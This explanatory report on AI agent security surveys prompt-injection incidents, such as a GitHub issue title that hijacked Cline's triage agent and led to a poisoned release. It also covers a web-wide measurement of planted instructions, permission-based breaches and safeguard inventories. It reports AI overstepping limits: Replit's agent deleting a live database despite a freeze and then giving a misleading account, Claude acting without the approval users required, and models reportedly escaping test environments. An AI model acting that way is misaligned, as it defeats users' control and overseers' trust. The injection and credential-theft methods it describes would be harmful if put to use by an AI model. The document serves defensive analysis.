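The maintainers of Cline, an AI coding agent, used another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (problem reports) that people post on GitHub. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the sorting agent would read its title. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, that agent could also run commands and edit files.

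On 17 February 2026, someone published an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. That figure can include downloads by automated systems and repeat installations, so fewer people may have been affected.

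Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attack with help from an AI tool. He found that Cline's main program was unchanged and that OpenClaw was legitimate software, so he thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point. It was still an attack, because people who installed the update got an agent with access to their computers without agreeing to it, though the known damage was fairly small.

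In Bargury's account, the attacker opened an issue on 27 January with instructions in its title, and the sorting agent installed the attacker's code. The code planted files in a cache, temporary storage that the project's automated jobs shared to save time. A nightly job that prepared new releases reused those files, which exposed the credentials for publishing Cline. SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the credentials, so the steps after the attacker opened the issue are less certain.

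The dates also differ between accounts. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploit eight days after the researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed the flaw on 9 February. Bargury dates the planted issue almost two weeks before that disclosure. The accounts are partly compatible if the attacker stole the credentials in January and used them in February.

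It's hard to imagine that anyone regarded the title of a public issue as internal data. Someone could more easily have regarded the cache that way, because the release job reused files that another job in the same project had apparently left there. The outside origin was easy to see when the text arrived but much harder to see one step later, as with supplier text that a clerk pastes into the coffee company's wiki.

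Khan had reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but got no response. The maintainers merged a fix about 30 minutes after he published his findings, so the repair doesn't seem to have been difficult. Perhaps nobody had read his messages, or somebody had read them and thought they could wait. Better training on prompt injection would help only in the second case.

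The fix also came too late to prevent the altered release eight days later, presumably because the stolen credentials still worked. Bargury thinks the attacker learned the method from a copy of the project that Khan had used for testing and left public, which would mean that a researcher's demonstration helped cause the attack.

### How often hostile instructions appear on the web

These cases show what outsiders can do, but not how many are trying. The largest measurement so far is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, about half of that month's edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

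Researchers searched the archive for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, then checked the matches, partly by grouping similar ones and partly by hand. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine instructions to a machine. Many of the others were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. A filter that blocked every page containing one of the phrases would have been wrong more than half the time.

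The genuine instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Khodayari and colleagues also report a larger total of 15,387 instructions, but this includes results from two other search services that they queried for suspicious phrases. That total is useful for studying what people write, but it would exaggerate how common the practice is.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions found | Hosts (roughly, separate sites) |
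|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Discourage reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

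An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Fewer than one in a thousand instructions were meant to extract information, which was the aim in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Many site owners seemed to want AI systems to leave their pages alone.

About 81% of the instructions in the archive came from site owners writing on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job postings, and only 220 instructions (2%) were in comments and similar contributions. The coffee company has more reason to worry about the last two groups, because in both of them people put text into systems that somebody else runs.

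Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats and asking the models only to summarise it. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models followed it in 8% of plain-text trials, and commercial closed models in 0.6% of trials across all formats. In six trials, a model recognised the planted instruction but still followed it.

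The test didn't include tools, so it can't show how often an agent would go on to take a harmful action. Low rates were also partly due to models failing on long pages before producing a usable summary. Most of the instructions were crude, whereas specialists wrote the EchoLeak email to attack one product.

#### Google's 32% rise

Google (2026) reported on 23 April that instructions it classed as malicious rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These were attempts to steal data or damage a user's computer. Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and had people review the results. Most of what it found was less serious, such as pranks and attempts to make AI systems recommend a business. Even the malicious instructions mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners.

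Google didn't publish the number of malicious instructions. A 32% increase could be from 2,500 to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, and the smaller increase could easily be chance. The archive's monthly editions also vary from 2 billion to 3 billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

More attempts don't necessarily lead to more successful attacks. If attempts rose by 32% while the share that succeeded fell by half, the number of successes would change by a factor of

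1.32 × 0.5 = 0.66

That would be a 34% fall. There could instead be a rise if companies gave agents more authority or attackers wrote better instructions. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, which seems plausible, but its scan measured only text on web pages.

Khodayari and colleagues started with pages that contained planted instructions in October 2025 and found that about two-thirds of those they could check already had planted instructions a year earlier. This doesn't give a growth rate, because they couldn't count instructions that had disappeared before October 2025.

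Both searches would probably have missed an email like the one in EchoLeak, even if somebody had published it as a web page, because that email avoided the usual phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, so it contains no private mailboxes or customer databases. The coffee company therefore can't use a rate of eight pages per million to estimate how many hostile emails it will receive.

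There are signs of more serious intent. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint's researchers thought that the same templates on several sites pointed to organised tools. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

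Demonstrations still attract much of the attention. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Their results show that agents remained vulnerable, but aren't evidence that criminals were also attacking them often.

### Did anyone believe that internal data was safe?

In ForcedLeak, a stranger's text gained influence once it was in an internal system, and the same probably happened with Cline's cache. This is good evidence that products can behave as if internal data were trusted, but much weaker evidence that their designers believed it was.

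A designer who knows the danger may still let an agent read outside messages alongside internal files, because customers find the agent more useful that way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all product teams believe internal data is safe. If 80% of those teams would build such an agent, and so would 60% of the others, the chance that a team which built one holds the belief is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

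Seeing the design would raise the estimate only from 50% to 57%. The design would be much more informative if teams without the belief hardly ever built such agents, but that is unlikely because these products are popular.

Slack's reply to PromptArmor is still the most direct evidence from an incident, although it didn't address whether the messages were trustworthy. The reply, Costa and colleagues' example of a trusted corporate database, and the security engineer's rating of private applications as less risky suggest that some specialists hold the belief in some form, but don't show how many do.

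Security companies sometimes make claims about developers' beliefs. Ravia told The Hacker News that flaws like EchoLeak would keep appearing partly because of "poor understanding of dependencies and the need for guardrails". He has studied these products closely and may be right, but he offered no evidence about what their developers understood. His company was also developing guardrails to sell.

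The reports are a poor sample of AI products too. Researchers tend to choose well-known targets and have little reason to publish an attack that failed. They also write after they know the outcome, which makes earlier decisions look worse. Khan's unanswered messages seem alarming now, but in early January they may have been among many unread reports.

Records from before an incident would be better evidence. Cline's maintainers added the flawed sorting job on 21 December 2025, and software projects often keep their discussions about such changes. If a maintainer asked at the time who could write an issue title, the answer would show what the team believed before the incident. Companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce probably have similar records in their design reviews, but they rarely publish them.

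## Incidents caused by approved connections and broad permissions

In some of the most damaging incidents involving AI products, somebody misused a connection that a company had approved, or a product had more authority than it needed. These incidents did not involve planted instructions. EchoLeak needed a model that would follow instructions planted in an email, but a stolen credential works just as well against software with no model. A security manager might conclude that companies should control access carefully and worry much less about what their staff believe about text.

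Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial test of this view. Two questions are useful for each. Would the damage have happened if everyone involved had known exactly who could write to the data? Would narrower permissions have prevented it while still letting the product do its job? The second question requires that the product still work because removing all permissions would prevent the damage in every case.

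### Stolen keys to Salesforce

Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to potential customers on companies' websites. Companies connected it to Salesforce so it could pass visitors' details to sales staff. A company approves the connection once, and Drift then receives an OAuth token, a string of characters it presents instead of a password. Anyone who copies the token can use it too.

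Between 8 and 18 August 2025, a thief used these tokens to steal data from companies' Salesforce databases. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google's finding that the thief first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each company's database, then exported the records and searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft later traced the theft to an intruder who had been in its GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.

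The chatbot's model did not contribute to this. Knowing exactly which strangers could type into the chat window would not have made a customer any less exposed.

Permissions made a clear difference to how much the thief could reach. The thief also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. According to Larsen and colleagues, those tokens worked only for mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift, so the thief couldn't open any others at the same company. Google makes Workspace and had a reason to emphasise this limit, but the access was still much narrower than the bulk exports from Salesforce.

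The identity-software company Okta is an even better comparison because it was targeted through the same supplier and by the same method as the companies that lost data. Okta reported that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed because Okta accepted such connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta is a security company, though, and its staff may have set the restriction because they already distrusted suppliers' tokens.

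Attackers stole the text of support cases from Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, through its connection to Drift, a chatbot that collects sales leads. The text included anything confidential that customers had pasted into the cases. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in it and replaced them. It's hard to see why a chatbot for sales leads would need to export thousands of support cases. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and described the theft in detail, but its account is mainly about the response rather than how anyone had decided what Drift should be able to access. Whoever approved the connection may have assumed that an established supplier was safe, as some interviewed developers did, or may have just accepted the permissions on the setup screen.

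Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesforce then disabled all its connections with Salesloft products, according to the security company Field Effect. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, replace any exposed credentials and limit how long sessions last. Cloudflare removed Salesloft's software, replaced the credentials of other services connected to its Salesforce system, and planned to keep replacing them weekly.

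Replacing tokens every week limits how long a stolen token works but not what it can reach. A thief who can export a database in an afternoon has plenty of time, and one who is still inside the supplier's systems can copy the new token too.

### Replit's agent and a code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from a user's descriptions, deleted a production database after a user told it to make no further changes. No outsider was involved. The user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, and he had spent more than a week building an application with the agent. The database held the application's live data, which by Lemkin's account included records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

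The agent's replies then indicated that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it. Another reply attributed the deletion to panic. News reports emphasized this explanation, but models generate such explanations afterwards from the conversation, so it's poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

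The agent disregarded a freeze instruction from Lemkin, the person it was working for, so knowing which text to trust would not have helped. The freeze was only a sentence in the model's context. If the agent's database login had covered only a test copy, the live data would have survived regardless of how the agent treated that sentence.

A different belief, that a model will reliably obey a clear order, may still have mattered. Someone who doubted this would have been less willing to give the agent access to live data. But Replit introduced automatic separation only after the incident, so its engineers were better able to prevent the deletion than a customer who was building an application by describing it.

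### An assistant that could reset passwords

The takeover of Instagram accounts looks more like prompt injection, because the attackers did talk to a model. Meta had its AI support assistant help people who were locked out of their accounts. On 1 June, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had used the assistant to take over other people's accounts, including that of the Obama White House. They didn't need to hide any instructions. Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a system that let it complete an account recovery by itself.

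Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives another explanation. It says that the assistant "functioned as intended" but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address in a request belonged to the account. Both explanations could be right, since an assistant with that much authority is safe only if some other program reliably refuses bad requests.

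If Meta's explanation is accurate, its engineers already knew not to take a stranger's word for an email address, and the check failed anyway. However, one of Meta's lawyers wrote the letter to a regulator, and a bug is easier to admit than a bad design. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* quotes a Meta announcement from the previous December that its systems recognised people's usual devices and familiar locations "better than ever". This suggests that Meta was relying partly on such signals, which are weak evidence that somebody owns an account.

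A narrower permission would have let the assistant send reset links only to the address already on the account, much like the coffee company's rule for replies. That would have stopped these takeovers, but it would also have shut out people who had lost access to their old email, and those people may need account recovery most. Human support staff could help them instead, but threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security that attackers trick support staff in the same way. Using a human would be safer only if that person asked for better proof than the assistant did.

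According to the attackers, the attack failed against accounts with a second login step, such as a code sent by text message. Account holders had to switch this protection on, but it didn't depend on what the assistant did or what its developers believed.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record 20,225 affected people. They date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, about six weeks later. SecurityWeek explains that the true number of victims may be lower because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

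### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026) describes an intrusion by the security startup Cathedral, whose AI agents entered through software that Anthropic bought from other companies. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers test its systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

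The 12 hours cover only the successful part of the attack, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes. Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, this supports the rival view, because the same attackers got further with the same tools through ordinary business products. Cathedral doesn't appear to have confirmed the failed attempts.

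Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. The data it reached included some business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage. Anthropic denied that Cathedral had reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) said that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed they were fixed.

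The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, because Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies and benefits from a dramatic result, and Anthropic needs to reassure its customers.

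Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. 凤凰网 reports that he considered the findings significant. He said connected outside applications are a difficult problem for companies in general, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws, so it isn't possible to tell whether narrower permissions would have been enough. If a flaw in an HR product exposed salaries stored there, limiting the product's connections would not have protected them, because an HR product has to hold salaries. If the agents got from a sales tool into Slack, a narrower connection between the two might have stopped them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that planted text misled a model. Anthropic's researchers also study prompt injection closely, so the company knew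 of the danger.

### How the four incidents compare

| Incident | What the access reached | Would knowing who could write the data have prevented it? | Would narrower permissions have sufficed? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Salesforce records at hundreds of companies and a few mailboxes | No | Probably; an address restriction stopped the attempt on Okta | Suppliers cancelled tokens; customers replaced credentials and removed connections |
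| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | No; the user's own instruction failed | Yes, a login for a test copy only | Replit separated development from production |
| Meta's assistant, April–May 2026 | Password resets for Instagram accounts | Only if it had led somebody to test the address check | Yes, but people without their old email would need another route | Meta disabled the tool and promised to fix the check |
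| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Some sales, HR and IT systems | Apparently not | Unknown, because the flaws are secret | Anthropic closed the access and suppliers fixed their products |

These cases support the rival view. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the damage in three of the four, while better knowledge of hostile text might have helped in one. Narrower permissions would also have reduced the possible damage from EchoLeak.

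Limiting access has another advantage, which is that nobody has to predict which supplier will fail. If the coffee company connects 40 products to its customer records and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

If only five of those products can open the records, the chance that a breach exposes them falls to

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

The manager can do this without knowing anything about prompt injection. The calculation is a little optimistic because it treats the suppliers as independent, when several of them may use the same login service or cloud host.

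### Who decides how broad a permission is

Narrower permissions can be the right remedy for an incident even when a mistaken belief led to the broad ones. In the Drift case, an obvious candidate is the belief that an approved supplier is safe. The rival view therefore gives more reason to doubt that beliefs about text matter than to doubt that beliefs matter in general.

Even specialists in permissions disagree about whether to trust suppliers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Some explicitly trust the suppliers of outside tools, others treat them as possible attackers, and six of the 21 don't specify which attackers they are meant to stop. One system, AC4A, relies on each tool's supplier to provide the code that enforces the user's limits, which would offer little protection if an intruder were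 already in the supplier's systems.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser. A customer who understood the risk could decline to use it but couldn't narrow its access, so the safeguard depends more on the product than on the customer's beliefs. When products do ask for permission, approval fatigue can still lead people to grant too much access.

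Beliefs about text still matter for harm that an agent can cause while doing its proper job. Narrow permissions wouldn't stop the coffee company's assistant from sending a customer a false bank account number from the wiki, because its job is to answer questions about invoices.

### Why counting causes is misleading

Whether access management explains *most* harm depends on the unit counted. Drift and Replit each count as one incident. But Drift may have exposed over 700 companies, so it would account for more than 99% of the affected organisations across the four cases. The 20,225 Instagram users barely affect that count, but they would make up most of a count of hijacked accounts.

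Disclosure rules also skew which incidents become public. Meta notified state officials because strangers had probably got into people's accounts. A company generally has no such duty when planted text makes its assistant give a wrong answer, and it may never find out that this happened. Even an official notice may not identify the cause, as in Maine's public register, where the Meta breach is described as "Other".

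Some victims don't know anything has happened. The Record reports that when Anthropic's models left their test environments and compromised three real organisations, none of the three noticed, and Anthropic didn't name them. Credential theft is often easier to reconstruct. The Drift thief deleted the export jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so investigators could tell companies where to look. A company has no equivalent log of a planted instruction unless it records everything its assistant reads.

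Suppose broad access and planted text each caused 100 harmful incidents. If companies detected and explained 60 of the broad-access incidents but only 10 of the planted-text ones, the public would see 70 cases. Broad access would account for 86% of those cases, although it caused only half of all the incidents. Publicity for prompt injection demonstrations makes planted text seem more common, but the demonstrations add very little to a count of actual harm.

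## Which safeguards products include and official guidance recommends

A company can only switch on safeguards that its products have. If no mail assistant on the market can mark a message as coming from a stranger, a manager will go without that safeguard whether or not they understand prompt injection. It therefore helps to know what products offered and what governments and industry bodies told companies to look for before asking what people's beliefs explain.

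### An inventory of 21 agent products

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 research papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026 and sorted the safeguards into five categories. All three also worked on the larger survey of prompt injection research that classed retrieved documents as partially trusted.

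| Safeguard | Products with it, out of 21 | Products named in the detailed lists | Papers | Add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | 16 (76%) | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | 15 (71%) | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Policy specification, or written rules | 14 (67%) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring, or automated checks of actions against the user's request | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

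The lists in the paper's appendix don't always match the headline counts. The figure of 14 for written rules seems to count sets of rules rather than products, since the list has three entries for Claude Code and two for the coding tool Cursor. It includes only 11 different products, which would be 52% of the sample. The list for runtime approval has 13 products instead of 15. These differences are too small to change the main result that three categories are common and two are absent.

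Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation, engineering blogs, suppliers' safety reports and incident reports, so they would have missed any safeguard that a supplier did not disclose. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and products. One of them classified the rest, and the other made spot checks.

The counts also cover the safeguards a product includes, which may differ from the ones its customers use. Many Claude Code users, for example, switch off the permission checks.

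The sample isn't ideal for the coffee company. Of the 17 products named in the detailed lists, nine are mainly for coding and five are kits or platforms for building agents. The lists don't include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was the product in the EchoLeak case and is probably the closest to the company's mail assistant.

The inventory has no row for filters either, because Wang and colleagues left out purely automated safeguards and studied only those in which a person takes part, at least by writing the request. Copilot already had a filter at the time of EchoLeak, and other suppliers have similar ones. Filters could be as common as approval prompts, and these figures wouldn't show it.

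### The five categories at the coffee company

Scope configuration might let the assistant's account open the service mailbox but not the payroll folder, and send mail only to the address on a customer's record. Some products enforce these limits by checking a list inside the application, a check that a bug or a successful injection can defeat. Others use the operating system or run the agent on a separate virtual machine, so an attacker would need a flaw in those as well.

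Most of these limits are easier to widen than to narrow. Each click on "always allow" adds to what an agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found no product that showed users how much the permissions had grown during a session. A clerk who allows a new recipient to settle one complaint could leave that address approved long after the complaint is resolved.

With runtime approval, the clerk would check each draft. Some prompts in the inventory contain only a request to allow an action, while others show the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a preview of the changes to a file or a summary of a plan. None of the types that Wang and colleagues describe would warn the clerk that the assistant had just read a stranger's email.

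Written rules can be much weaker than they sound. The developer could add a sentence to the standing instructions telling the assistant never to send customer records outside the company, or write a rule that makes the mail software reject any message containing more than one customer's details. Both count as policy specification, but the first works only if the model obeys. Wang and colleagues say that 5 of the 14 sets of rules depend on the model's obedience in this way. Jason Lemkin's order to Replit's agent to stop changing things also depended on it.

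Trust labelling would mark everything from the mailbox as outside text. While any of that text was in the model's context, the software would block messages to new addresses. The clerk wouldn't have to notice anything, but somebody would have to decide which sources count as outside.

With intent anchoring, a second program compares each of the assistant's actions with the clerk's request. If the clerk asked the assistant to clear the overnight mail, the program would block a search for every customer's record because it would seem unrelated to that task. The program might allow a change to one customer's bank details because that could be part of the task.

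Both missing categories have done well in tests. Wang and colleagues report that Fides, a labelling system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, blocked every prompt injection in its evaluation. Attacks succeeded 2.07% of the time against Task Shield, which checks actions against the user's request. Both results come from the designers' own evaluations, and the defence StruQ also looked strong until other researchers wrote attacks specifically against it. Still, the zeros don't mean that no working version existed.

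### Products in which a model gives permission

Wang and colleagues state that no product in use trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Michael and Roesner found something different when they tried their five commercial agents a month or two later. (The 21 proposed systems in their survey are research designs, not the 21 products in the inventory.)

The clearest case was the Claude chatbot, whose users can set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude sometimes created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by blocking the tool.

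A draft does little harm because nobody has sent it. But a clerk who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked every time, and wouldn't know that a model was sometimes answering instead.

OpenAI was more open about this in Codex, which has a setting, off by default, that lets a model review actions in the user's place. Once on, the setting applies to every tool in the session, so a user can't let the model review harmless file edits while still reviewing outgoing messages themselves. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission. It also refused to send a test email worded like a prompt injection, so in that case a model made the permissions stricter.

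The conflict with the inventory comes partly from definitions. CrewAI, a kit for building agents, can have a model judge an agent's output. Wang and colleagues counted this feature as a written rule because the model checks the output against a developer's written instructions. Their category of intent anchoring covers only checks against the user's own request. In the papers they reviewed, such a check blocks actions that don't fit the request, whereas Claude seemed to allow an action because it did fit. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

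Later releases don't fully explain what the inventory omits. Codex's review setting may have arrived after April, but Anthropic announced Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides most approvals, in late March, within the period the inventory covers. Wang and colleagues cite Claude Code documentation from 2025, so they may have missed it.

The count of zero is therefore defensible if it means only that none of the 21 products advertised a separate check of actions against the user's request. The broader statement about models not deciding alone was probably already out of date in April, and became more so in August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A count of products with runtime approval can now include some in which a person sees very few of the decisions.

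Michael and Roesner also point out that following the user's intent is sometimes the wrong aim. A customer-service agent has many users who want different things, and some are dishonest. Meta's assistant treated the people who took over Instagram accounts as its users, so a check that each action served the user's request would have approved the password resets.

### Trust labelling since April

None of the five agents that Michael and Roesner tried let users label data by how much they trusted it. The products are closed source, so the researchers couldn't see whether any used labels internally. Wang and colleagues report that Salesforce does, but they left its labels out of the count because customers can't see them. The zero in the inventory therefore means that no product offered labels customers could use, though some may use them internally.

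Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of Costa and colleagues' system, which is another sign that trust labelling has moved beyond research papers. It doesn't show that the coffee company could buy a mail assistant and switch it on.

Some suppliers use a weaker technique related to trust labelling. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods that change how outside text looks so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. These methods mark the text but don't limit what the agent may do after reading it, so they still depend on the model's judgement.

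The Forum also describes CaMeL, a research design that turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from while the program runs. The Forum says the system can always identify exactly where each piece of data originated, which seems too strong a claim for a company wiki. CaMeL's records could show that a paragraph came from the wiki, but not that a clerk had copied it from a supplier's email, unless somebody had recorded that earlier.

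Even in the three research proposals that let users set security labels, Michael and Roesner found that people often label their own request but not the outside data or the tools. Labeling the request is less useful to the coffee company. The clerk could mark "clear the overnight mail" as confidential, but that wouldn't help the assistant treat a message in the mailbox as untrusted.

How much can a count of zero rule out? If the 21 products were a random sample, the highest share *p* of all products with trust labelling that would still give a zero 5% of the time satisfies

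(1 − *p*)^21 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 13%

As many as one product in eight could have had the safeguard in April without appearing in the inventory. The estimate is rougher still because the researchers chose well-known products. Neither study covers releases from the second half of 2026, when the research designs and a good deal of bad publicity could have prompted suppliers to add it. A buyer today would need to ask suppliers whether their products include it.

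### What the written guidance says about data

Official guidance shows how governments and industry bodies, rather than individual companies, understand the risk. Four documents from 2025 and 2026 cover agents or AI systems in general, and they differ on which data companies should distrust.

#### The joint government guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with co-authors from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May.

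Its main advice is to limit agents' authority. It lists excessive privileges as the first risk and tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. It also says to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the coffee company's assistant, which reads customer records and writes to customers.

The guidance warns about hostile text in phishing emails, web search results and the output of tools. Its warnings about an organisation's own documents are mostly that an agent with access to so much sensitive material will attract thieves. In one sentence, it recommends that agents consider "the trust level of data sources" when they make decisions.

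The two practices the guidance recommends under that sentence are rather disappointing. One is to give the prompt a clear order of priority among instructions, which works only if the model follows the order. The other is to retrieve relevant documents so that the model makes up fewer answers. This may well improve accuracy, but it adds text to the context, and at the coffee company some of that text would come from pasted supplier emails. The guidance covers proving the identity of agents in much more detail, with six practices in the design section alone.

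David C's rule about lowering an agent's privileges to match the writer's is missing, even though the NCSC is one of the co-authors.

Other, more useful parts of the guidance recommend filters for planted instructions, lists of approved tools, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. They also recommend logging what information an agent retrieved, which would help investigators after an incident.

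#### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published on 3 June, explains prompt injection as a failure to separate "trusted internal instructions" from "untrusted external data". This is a clear introduction, but it leaves out two kinds of text: internal data, such as the coffee company's wiki, and external text stored internally, such as the customer's message in the company's database. A reader who relied on this distinction alone could easily classify both as internal and assume they are safe.

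The brief warns that an agent can store a planted instruction in its memory and act on it much later, after the original source is gone. It advises companies not to rely on detection alone and to set fixed limits outside the model, where planted text can't override them. It also cautions that human approval may create "the illusion of oversight" if people click through the approval prompts.

#### OWASP's list for agents

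OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with more than 100 contributors. The first risk on the list is "agent goal hijack", in which malicious content changes an agent's goal, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a version of the list for testing AI systems, lists four controls for the first risk. The first control is to treat all natural-language inputs as untrusted, including users' text, uploaded documents, retrieved content, emails, calendar entries and messages from other agents. "Retrieved content" would cover the wiki page on refunds, whether it is inside or outside the firewall. Of the advice in these four documents, this comes closest to a recommendation to check who could have written the text.

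The rule is hard to apply as it stands because it also covers the clerk's request, and the assistant has to act on somebody's words. A company that distrusts every input equally still has to decide whether the clerk's order to send a refund should count for more than a stranger's. In practice, the company would need to check all inputs but give authority only to some, so it would still have to label them.

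OWASP also recommends "least agency", which Aikido's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes a little further than least privilege, so the coffee company's assistant might have permission to send mail but still have to stop after writing each draft.

#### ETSI's standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *TS 104 223* in April 2025. In December it became a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, with very similar wording. ETSI counts 13 main principles and 72 detailed ones that an organisation can track.

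The standard covers all kinds of AI systems, and it is dated. It mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction but not in the requirements. Its examples for threat modelling are data poisoning and two attacks that reveal what was in the training data. It requires developers who train on public data to document where they got it, and suggests keeping the web address and date. It has no similar rule for documents an agent fetches while working.

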